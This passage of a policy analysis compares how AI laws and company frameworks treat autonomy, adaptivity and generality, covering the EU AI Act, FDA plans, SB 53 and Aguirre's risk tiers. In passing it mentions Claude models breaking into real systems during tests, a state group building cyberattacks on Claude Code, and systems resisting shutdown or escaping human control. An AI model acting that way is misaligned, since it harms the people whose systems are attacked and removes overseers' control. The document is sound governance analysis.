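| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Part of another threshold | Re-testing trigger | Absent |
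| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Part of another threshold | Re-testing trigger | Part of another threshold |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Own threshold, as a checkpoint | Re-testing trigger | Absent |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Part of another threshold | Re-testing trigger | Absent |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) | Part of another threshold | Re-testing trigger | Absent |
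| Meta (2025) | Part of another threshold | Absent | Absent |
| xAI (2025) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | Part of another threshold | Absent, though later tested | Absent |

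## How do laws and regulators treat the three?

Lawmakers have gone a little further than the companies. The EU AI Act lets regulators consider autonomy, adaptivity and generality when deciding which models need extra safeguards. But neither the Act nor the main US state laws on advanced AI set a numerical threshold for any of the three. Their most important numerical thresholds are for training compute.

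### How the EU AI Act defines AI

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as chatbots or hiring tools, and for the models inside them. It defines an AI system as one that has "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to produce its output (AGORA, *EU AI Act*, 2024).

The first two parts of this definition exclude very little. A low level of autonomy is enough, and the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a chatbot with fixed weights that answers one question at a time still qualifies. The requirement to infer excludes more, because a recital to the Act leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Knight Capital's order router would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even though it is the clearest case of harm from autonomy. Such programs are covered instead by financial law, under which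 EU firms that trade by algorithm must limit the size and number of their orders and be able to cancel all of them at once.

For models, the key property is generality. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't specify how to test this. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Compute is a poor measure of breadth, and the Commission allows for exceptions both among models that meet these criteria and among those that don't.

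This part of the Act doesn't cover a model that isn't general enough, however dangerous its one skill may be. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, as having systemic risk, partly because the Act's criteria mention biological sequences. ESM3 was trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Act's threshold for systemic risk. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it would first have to accept that a model for designing proteins performs a wide range of distinct tasks. That seems debatable, and the Commission would not have to decide it under a rule about dangerous biological skill.

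### Designating a model

Under the EU AI Act, one of the two ways a general-purpose model can be classed as having systemic risk is by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, but can try to show that the model is less capable than the presumption implies.

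The second way is for the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a panel of scientific experts alerts it. Annex XIII lists seven criteria, one of which covers all three properties. Under this criterion, the Commission considers a model's test results, including the number of tasks it can do without further training, its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks", its level of autonomy, its scalability and its access to tools.

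Adaptability in this sense differs slightly from adaptivity because it includes learning that disappears when a conversation ends. Evaluators can test adaptability before release, but the criterion doesn't directly cover what a deployed copy has learned.

The Annex sets no numerical threshold for any of these properties, but it presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The recital on the power of designation (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The Commission nevertheless tells companies that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". The two statements are compatible if autonomy settles close cases. For instance, the Commission might designate a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations if it could run for days with access to many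 tools, but not a similar model that could only hold short conversations.

Autonomy alone might not be enough, though. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the Act as requiring both highly advanced capabilities and a systemic risk resulting from them. A small model that could run a warehouse unsupervised for a month would probably not meet the first requirement.

Developers generally can't avoid the classification by adding safeguards. In the Commission's view, safeguards may make a systemic risk acceptable, but the model still presents that risk. A company that required a person to approve every action its model took would therefore reduce the model's permitted autonomy without changing its legal status.

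There is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model because of its autonomy, adaptability or range of tasks. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document listed the detailed criteria for designation among the tasks to postpone. The expert panel, whose remit includes classifying models, was only appointed around June, according to *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (era.gv.at, 2026). The Commission also has little need to designate the leading models, which already exceed the training compute threshold, so the power matters mainly for smaller models.

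Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. These requests can lead to enforcement, but they don't designate anything.

The European Commission could make the criteria more precise without a new Act. *Article 52* allows it to update Annex XIII through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament and member states can block. It could in principle use this power to specify a time horizon or a test of learning.

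One proposal made for the Commission's research centre would instead combine benchmark results into one weighted score, with a threshold based on a reference model (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). The weights come from principal component analysis, which gives more weight to tests whose results rise and fall together. If a test of learning after release were uncorrelated with all the others, the method would give it a weight of zero, and a model could become far more adaptive without any change in its score. That is acceptable if the aim is to measure general capability, but such a score couldn't replace a measure of adaptivity.

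### The Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

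The safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* separates the properties more clearly than the Act does. Its Appendix 1.3.1 lists 14 kinds of capability that companies must consider as possible sources of systemic risk. "Capabilities to operate autonomously" and "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks" are separate entries, alongside cyberattack, long-term planning and self-replication. Generality has no entry of its own, and the closest is the ability to handle several kinds of material, such as text, sound and video.

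Autonomy comes up again in Appendix 1.3.3, which covers affordances and the setting in which people use a model, and gives the degree of autonomy as an example of the level of human oversight. The earlier entry is about how autonomously a model can act, while this one is about how autonomously it is allowed to act. If a model could work alone for a week but a product stopped it every hour for approval, the developer would have to consider both facts.

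Under the Code, companies consider autonomy and adaptability separately when they look for risks, but the Code doesn't set a threshold for either. Each company defines its own risk tiers and decides which safeguards a model needs at each tier.

The Code is more specific about when an assessment goes out of date. A company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been seriously weakened. Examples of such grounds are:

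- A condition that the company had identified in advance as undermining its case has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, perhaps through more training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- People are using the model differently, or have built it into different systems.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
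- Better tests or other new evidence suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other changes, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. Harmful learning would usually fall into the second group, so the deadline would depend on when the company notices it.

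Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. OpenAI's version of the first exception mentions only capabilities. This one is narrower, so it would not excuse a company from reporting drift like SE-Agent's.

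Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they choose. The Code suggests basing those points on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computation per answer or affordances. A company could also use the number of conversations a system has learned from, but it doesn't have to.

### Change after release in the EU

The Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from one large pretraining run as the same model, so the developer cannot escape its duties by renaming an update. This also means that a model could learn for years and still legally be the model the developer first released.

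Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. Saving notes to memory uses no training compute, so a customer could transform an agent's behaviour that way without approaching the limit.

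The rules for high-risk AI systems deal with learning more directly. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and controlling some safety equipment. A developer must check that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the developer didn't plan for in the first check and that affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

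Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the developer specified them in advance and included them in the first check. For example, a hiring tool could adjust how it weighs applicants' experience without a new check if its developer had described and tested that kind of adjustment. If the tool began to monitor existing employees, its purpose would have changed and the developer would need a new check.

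Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased output affects what it learns later. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly gives low scores to applicants who have taken a career break. Recruiters interview only those with high scores, so the tool gets no data showing that the others would have done well, and each round of hiring seems to confirm its mistake. Developers must design the system to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, but the article doesn't limit how much the system may learn.

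The Act also requires human oversight to suit a high-risk system's autonomy and the setting in which people use it. It is harder to say whether a general agent counts as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents' general-purpose design and adaptability make their uses hard to predict. If a developer describes its agent as an office assistant but customers use it to screen applicants, it is unsettled whether that description would keep the agent out of the high-risk category.

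None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless someone significantly modifies them. It isn't clear whether gradual learning would count as a significant modification, so a system that went on sale in 2027 might keep learning for years outside the rules.

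### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical devices in advance. Makers normally need a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, they can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can later make the changes it describes without applying again.

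A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact. The FDA's guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and for versions that differ between hospitals, so a plan could in principle cover a device that learns while in use.

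An early example is Caption Guidance, heart ultrasound software that the FDA authorised in February 2020. It helps people without specialist training take usable images by showing them how to move the probe and judging image quality. In the main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients. The images were good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's left ventricle in 98.8% of patients.

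The FDA's rule for this class of device requires a protocol for future changes. The protocol must identify the level of change to the technical specifications or approved use that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For changes below that level, the protocol must state what the maker will measure, how it will analyse the results and what result counts as a pass.

Suppose the maker wanted to retrain the software on more scans so that it judged image quality better. If the protocol covered such retraining, the maker could release the new version under the plan only if it passed the agreed tests. The FDA authorised the software for adults, so extending it to children would change the approved use and require a new application. So would teaching it to diagnose heart disease instead of helping someone take a picture.

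If a plan's pass mark let each version be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could make the software ten points worse even if every update passed. Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one would prevent this.

A change control plan is the closest existing thing to an adaptivity threshold, because it limits how far a device can change before someone must reassess it. But it works partly because the device has a narrow use, so its maker can list the likely changes and specialists can agree on what a good heart image looks like. Nobody could write a comparable list for an assistant that drafts contracts, fixes software and gives advice about grief. A plan for such a system might have to specify what must not change, such as its refusal to help with weapons.

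### US laws on advanced models

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one.

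Generality is part of the law's definition of a foundation model, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Autonomy is part of its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the risk of a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, if this contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Autonomy therefore affects which dangers a developer must assess, but not whether the law applies to its model.

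SB 53 also counts later training towards the compute total, as Zhang Ying notes in 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). A model released after 9 × 10²⁵ operations would reach the threshold after ten months if its developer used 10²⁴ operations a month to update its weights from users' feedback. The law therefore responds to learning in a limited way, but it counts the computation used rather than the change in behaviour, and it doesn't count memories.

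New York's RAISE Act is similar, especially after the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on when she signed it in December 2025. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The version the legislature first passed went further on autonomy by counting a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a possible safety incident.

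US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a federal testing programme before release. Its definition of "artificial superintelligence" requires versions of all three properties. The AI must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people in most fields, and potentially change its own functions in ways that could escape human control. Requiring all three may be reasonable for defining an extreme danger, but as a general trigger for safeguards it would miss most of the harm that autonomy has caused so far.

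### Britain and Singapore

The UK government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation defined AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity makes it hard to explain why a system produced a result, and autonomy makes it hard to assign responsibility for what the system does. The government wanted existing regulators to apply this definition in their own fields, so it didn't set threshold levels of either.

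The white paper defines adaptivity much more broadly than learning after release. It includes systems whose weights are fixed after training, such as some chatbots, because training can give them abilities that nobody programmed. The definition is useful for deciding what counts as AI, but it can't separate systems that keep learning after release from those that don't.

Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, focuses more on deployment. It recommends that organisations consider an agent's autonomy together with its access to sensitive data, its power to change things and whether anyone could undo its actions. It then recommends limiting the agent's tools and permissions, and requiring a person's approval at important points, such as before a payment. It also warns that people may approve actions without properly checking them, and recommends a gradual release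 with continued monitoring.

This approach suits permitted autonomy better than a compute limit does. But the organisation deploying the agent decides how risky the agent is, and the framework sets no common scale for that judgement and no penalty for getting it wrong.

| Law or policy | Autonomy | Adaptivity | Generality | Main numerical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | One factor in designation | Ability to learn new tasks is one factor in designation | Required for the rules to apply | 10²⁵ operations |
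| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Affects the oversight required | Unplanned changes may need a new check | Not required | None |
| FDA change control plans | Not a separate test | Changes must stay within an authorised plan | Limited by the device's approved use | Pass marks set for each device |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Later training counts towards compute | Part of the definition of a covered model | 10²⁶ operations |
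| UK white paper (2023) | Part of the definition of AI | Part of the definition of AI, in a broad sense | Not part of the definition | None |
| Singapore's agent framework (2026) | One factor in assessing risk | Continued monitoring | Not a separate factor | None |

### Liability for systems that learn

Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that laws such as the AI Act and SB 53 treat a model as a finished product. If models learned from each user, there could eventually be at least as many versions as users. Compute at release and audits would both become less reliable guides to which versions were dangerous. A model might pass a safety test for biological weapons because it lacked certain skills, then gradually learn them in a university laboratory without anyone there intending it.

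Learning would also make it harder to decide who should pay for harm. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective steps to prevent its model from discriminating by race. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent then uses it in a way that unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't have recognised the danger. The developer understands the technology best but no longer controls what the model learns. The software company, which comes between them, may know the most about discrimination in insurance.

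Leading developers now usually have both the expertise and the control, which makes them convenient to regulate. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could separate expertise from control. That would also weaken the proposal to regulate companies rather than individual models, since good practice during development might not prevent a model from changing harmfully later.

The AI Act answers part of this question. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its provider's duties. If the insurance tool's learning stayed within its provider's plan, it would not count as a substantial modification, and the provider would remain responsible for meeting the Act's requirements. The insurance agent's employer would still have its own duties, such as overseeing the tool.

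The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, is more explicit about learning. It makes manufacturers liable for injury, property damage and some loss of data caused by defective products, including software. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Manufacturers normally have a defence if a defect arose after the sale, but they lose it if the defect came from software or updates still under their control. A company that hosts a learning assistant on its own servers would therefore find it hard to avoid liability by blaming what the assistant learned after the sale. It is less clear whether that holds for a copy that learns on a customer's computer. The directive also wouldn't help the victims in Wilf-Townsend's example, because it doesn't cover discrimination alone.

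Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that much of this is speculative, but agents with stored memories already pose a milder version of the problem. Regulators could monitor individual copies, which would reduce users' privacy somewhat, or limit how developers let their systems learn. The second option seems more practical for a system that serves millions of people, because a regulator can examine a learning method far more easily than it can examine every copy.

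### Gains from outside the model

A law aimed at models can also miss improvements unrelated to learning. Goemans and colleagues call these non-model gains and describe three main kinds. Inference gains come from using more computation on each answer. Systems gains come from tools, better instructions, specialised retraining or several agents working together. Asset gains come from giving a model something its developer never had, such as classified data or a government's expertise in nuclear physics.

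These gains can be large and require little extra compute. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Specialised data can sometimes improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. If a gain of that size applied to a dangerous skill, a model trained with 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with 10²⁶, California's threshold.

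A developer can't test a model before release in every system that outsiders might build around it. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code for cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues use this case to show how outsiders can combine a model with tools in ways its developer didn't anticipate. Once someone finds an effective combination, others can copy it for almost nothing.

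The criticism applies more to compute thresholds than to the Code of Practice. Under the Code, developers should consider the software around a model and the computation available when people use it, as far as they can reasonably foresee both. They may also have to update their report when a model gets new tools. But these duties fall on the model's developer. A company that builds a powerful agent from someone else's model, without retraining it, would not become a model provider under the Commission's one-third test, though the Act's rules for AI systems might still apply.

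Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers test what a person could get a model to do with a given budget and amount of time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. This would make tests more realistic, since a criminal with $1,000 and a government with $100 million pose different dangers. They also recommend rules for the systems built on models, the companies that provide them, interactions between agents, and the cloud services that agents run on. A cloud company might notice an unusually large group of agents that no single model developer could see.

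One objection is that regulators should concentrate on the underlying model because it still matters most. Goemans and colleagues agree that rules for models should remain, but expect them to achieve less as other gains grow. They accept that some of their alternatives face serious legal and technical obstacles. Monitoring cloud customers, for example, could expose confidential business information, and it wouldn't cover someone who ran an open model on their own machines.

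The case for looking beyond the model is strongest for permitted autonomy and memory, because both can change without further training. It is weaker for generality, because a developer can measure much of it before release. But tools can also widen the range of tasks a model can do, so even a careful assessment of generality would need updating when a customer connected the model to a laboratory or a bank.

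## Should each property have its own threshold?

The main AI laws and company frameworks currently set no numerical limit on autonomy, adaptivity or generality. The fullest proposal for such thresholds, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, uses intelligence instead of adaptivity. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sorts AI systems into five risk tiers, mainly by counting how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree.

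### Aguirre's risk tiers

Under this scheme, a system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, which for a general system means a broad range of tasks.

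| Tier | Trigger | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
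| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, plus a permanent kill switch and resistance to misuse, among other things |
| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the cap |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

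The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Aguirre is affiliated with, had published stricter requirements for the same tiers a month earlier in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). An RT-3 system would need a mathematical proof that people could control it, including that it would never resist shutdown. The Institute hopes that AI will soon write powerful programs that people can verify in this way, but until then the requirement would amount to a ban. The Institute places AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in RT-1 because it is superhuman at one task but neither autonomous nor general. It places OpenAI's o3 in RT-2 because o3 is both intelligent and general.

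Aguirre argues that the most acute dangers arise where autonomy, generality and intelligence are all high. Even developers can't foresee everything a general system will do. Autonomy leaves people less chance to step in, and intelligence makes the system more likely to succeed at whatever it attempts. So far only humans combine all three, and Aguirre thinks a machine that did so could replace people entirely instead of serving as their tool. When one property is missing, people keep some control. A self-driving car can't hack computers, and a brilliant chatbot that can't act on its own depends on people to carry out its advice.

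The proposed liability rules follow the same logic. Developers of a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they were not at fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. The ordinary rules would apply if a developer showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive. The tiers therefore fit a roughly additive model of risk, with a step up for each property, while the liability rules are closer to the multiplicative model because most of the extra burden comes with the third property.

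The argument is persuasive about the danger of losing control over very capable systems, but much less relevant to a trading program like Knight Capital's router, which lost a large sum in 45 minutes. Aguirre lists financial trading bots as strong in autonomy, so they would be in RT-1, but the requirements for that tier are vague. Aguirre also defines AI as software that learns from data or experience, which would exclude Knight Capital's router because it followed fixed rules.

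Counting properties also works badly for biology. A narrow, passive model with expert skill in virology is strong only in intelligence, which would put it in RT-1 with AlphaFold. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that such a model should probably go in a higher tier. Placing it there requires combining the count with a judgement about which skills are dangerous.

Learning has no tier of its own because Aguirre includes it in generality. A pricing program that learns is still narrow, so it would stay in RT-1 whether it learned every day or never. A general assistant would also stay in the same tier after six months of learning from its users. Aguirre's definition, like the EU AI Act's criterion for adaptability, doesn't cover what a deployed copy has learned.

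The yes-or-no scoring is hard to apply to today's best agents. They can finish tasks that take a person about a week, so they are strong in both autonomy and generality by Aguirre's definitions. It is less clear whether they match experts across a broad range of tasks, because leading models fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its own work. One debatable judgement about intelligence could therefore decide whether a developer needed a government's approval before training.

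Building a passive system may also be a less useful option than it sounds. A system counts as passive only if it would have little ability to act even after modest modification, but adding some software is often enough to turn a capable chat model into an agent. Aguirre acknowledges that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

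### Other ways to separate the properties

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), which set out the Morris scheme for grading performance, treats autonomy separately from the other properties. It rates a system's breadth as either narrow or general. A separate scale describes how people use the system, from no AI at Level 0, through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent at Level 5. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users choose the level, so a hospital might use a highly capable general model only as a consultant.

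This separation is close to the one between autonomous capability and permitted autonomy, and events since 2023 support it. *Levels of AGI* predicted that full autonomy would probably arrive with systems at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. But by early 2026, experienced users of Claude Code often let it run without manual approval, although nobody had shown that it was near that level on most tasks. A regulator who inferred autonomy from capability would have underestimated how much autonomy users were giving it.

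Like Aguirre, *Levels of AGI* counts learning new skills as part of generality. It sets no safeguards for any level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to its sorting systems into only two categories, narrow and general, because they think forecasts of a system's impact depend on how general it is.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) comes closer to setting numerical thresholds, with separate minimum scores for autonomy and generality that both reach 0.90 just below the top level. One of its lower levels, for self-improving AI, requires at least seven consecutive days of improvement in at least one field, which is similar to an adaptivity threshold. But a system has to meet every minimum to move up a level. Fixed automation that scores 0.95 for autonomy on scripted work therefore stays at level zero, where a program like Knight's would also be. Requiring every minimum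 may be reasonable for measuring progress towards AGI, but it would be a poor way to decide who needs safeguards.

In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) propose "dimensional governance", in which regulators would track a system's position on three dimensions: decision authority (who makes the decision), process autonomy (how far the system runs without human intervention) and accountability (who is responsible for the outcome). They would then draw category boundaries along these dimensions, much as doctors use body mass indexes of 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese". Regulators could move the boundaries as circumstances changed.

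Engin and Hand's scheme leaves out generality and gives learning no dimension of its own, but it deals well with gradual changes in permitted autonomy. For example, a hospital might introduce a diagnostic system as an adviser. If doctors come to trust it so much that they rarely overrule it, the system is making the decisions in practice, though nobody has changed its software or official role. Engin and Hand would have the hospital monitor this shift and tighten oversight before it went too far. They also identify the point at which people can no longer check every output and must rely on samples, which would be a sensible place for a threshold.

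Engin and Hand warn that movable boundaries can create uncertainty if the rules change too often. They note that changes to the criteria for autism in 1987 and 1994 directly affected how many people received a diagnosis. Their other model is a lender that relaxes its standards in good times and tightens them in bad ones. But a lender that misjudges a borrower loses its own money, while an AI developer that relaxed its own threshold could leave most of the harm to other people. This is a good reason to have a regulator move the boundaries.

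### Three rules applied to five systems

The invented scores below, which run from 0 to 4, illustrate the choice between separate and combined thresholds. Hazard means how much harm a system could do with its skills in its own field.

| System | Autonomy | Adaptivity | Generality | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program with fixed rules | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pricing program that learns | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
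| Chatbot with fixed weights | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Coding agent with memory | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Genetic design model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A regulator could apply any of three rules to these scores. The separate rule flags a system if autonomy, adaptivity or generality is at least 3. The combined rule flags it only if all three are at least 2. The hazard rule starts with the hazard score, adds one point for each property at 3 or more, and flags the system if the total is at least 4.

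| System | Separate rule | Combined rule | Hazard rule (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged (3) |
| Pricing program | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged (3) |
| Chatbot | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged (4) |
| Coding agent | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged (5) |
| Genetic design model | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged (4) |

The separate rule is the only one that catches the trading program, the kind of system with the clearest record of harm from autonomy alone. But it misses the genetic design model, which has the highest hazard score. Its most likely false alarm is the pricing program, which has a hazard score of only 1, although a competition authority might not consider that a false alarm. It also flags the chatbot solely for its breadth, so it would flag an equally broad chatbot with a hazard score of zero.

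The combined rule raises no obvious false alarms, but it misses four of the five systems. Like Aguirre's RT-3, it requires every property at once. A customer who gave the chatbot a memory and let it work through tasks alone could raise its autonomy and adaptivity to 2, and the rule would then flag it. A developer could also exempt the coding agent by restricting its memory until its adaptivity fell to 1. Exempting it would be a mistake if the main danger was an attack within a single long session, as when Claude models broke into real systems during tests.

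Under the hazard rule, each strong property lowers the amount of hazard a regulator will accept. The rule flags a system with no strong properties at a hazard of 4, and one with two strong properties at a hazard of 2. It flags the design model but misses the trading program. If the trading program handled a large share of a national market, its hazard might rise to 3, which would be enough to flag it. The rule would also flag the program if it were given the ability to learn and this raised its adaptivity to 3. It would flag the pricing program if that program set the price of essential medicines and its hazard rose to 2.

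The chatbot's developer could get it past the hazard rule without making it any safer. Removing enough harmless knowledge to lower the chatbot's generality to 2 would reduce its total to 3, and the rule would no longer flag it.

A much simpler rule would flag any system with a hazard of at least 3. It would pick out the same three systems in the table as the hazard rule, but it would miss an autonomous, general agent with a hazard of 2. It would also catch a passive, narrow tool with a hazard of 3, which the hazard rule would miss. The hazard rule's extra tests are worth having only if autonomous, general agents with a hazard of 2 are common or dangerous enough.

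The rules also differ in how sensitive they are to scoring errors. A one-point error in a single score would not change any result under the separate rule. Only one such error, in the coding agent's adaptivity score, could change a result under the combined rule. Under the hazard rule, a one-point error in the hazard score would change the result for every system except the coding agent. This is partly a coincidence of these particular scores, but it shows how much the hazard rule depends on measuring hazard well.

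### What experts said about thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. The team recruited from the OECD's network of AI policy experts and among AI researchers outside it. Ratings ran from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

On average, participants supported several thresholds with different purposes and metrics (1.13) and opposed a single threshold for training compute (−0.53). In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 11 discussed autonomy as a basis for thresholds, and some of them mentioned self-replication and expert-level manipulation as abilities to look for.

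This mildly supports a threshold on autonomy but provides very little evidence about adaptivity or generality. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never explicitly asked whether thresholds were appropriate, so the survey may have implied they were. The answers also predate most of the agents now in use.

### Are the properties the right target?

Autonomy, adaptivity and generality are not harmful in themselves. A thermostat runs for years without supervision and a spam filter may learn every day, but people don't need protection from either.

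But laws often limit things that are harmless in themselves. Governments set speed limits because speed makes crashes more likely and more severe, and because the police can measure it. A limit on autonomy is defensible for similar reasons where mistakes are serious and hard to undo. The comparison works less well for generality, because a broader system may be safer at a given task. *Levels of AGI* also lists risks at low levels of autonomy, such as people trusting an AI consultant too much, and predicts that expert-level systems will make fewer mistakes than weaker ones. Danger therefore doesn't rise as steadily with these properties as it does with speed.

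Koessler and colleagues would start from risk, which is more principled because it concerns the harm itself. If regulators first decided how much risk society would accept, companies would have less room to declare their model's risk acceptable after the fact. Regulators could also direct safety work to where it prevents the most harm. Thresholds for separate properties don't offer this guidance. A developer can't use them to judge whether an extra hour of unsupervised work is worse than an extra month of stored memories, because the two have no common unit.

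Estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and Schuett and colleagues' participants agreed that this makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.23). They wanted risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (1.22), but were evenly balanced on whether exceeding one should automatically block a release (0.00).

Regulators can use a tolerable level of harm to set a limit on a property, such as how long a system runs between checks. Suppose a regulator decides that no single unnoticed fault should cost more than $1 million. An agent that can spend $50,000 an hour could then work for 20 hours between checks. Knight Capital's trading program lost about $10 million a minute, so something would have had to stop it within six seconds. The regulator has to estimate only the most a system could lose in a given time, which is much easier than estimating the probability of a fault. This method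 is harder to apply to harms with no obvious rate, such as the spread of a dangerous idea for a weapon.

### Measurement and evasion

Measures of generality are the least developed of the three. *Levels of AGI* leaves open which tasks a test should include and what share of them a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the DeepMind scheme has no settled procedure for revising its levels or choosing its benchmarks, and that both decisions remain tied to DeepMind. A legal threshold would need such a procedure, preferably run by an organization that doesn't sell the models.

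Autonomy is easier to measure than generality, although METR's tests can no longer put an upper limit on what the best models can do. Adaptivity falls somewhere in between, because it is simple to count a system's interactions but hard to find out whether they have made it dangerous.

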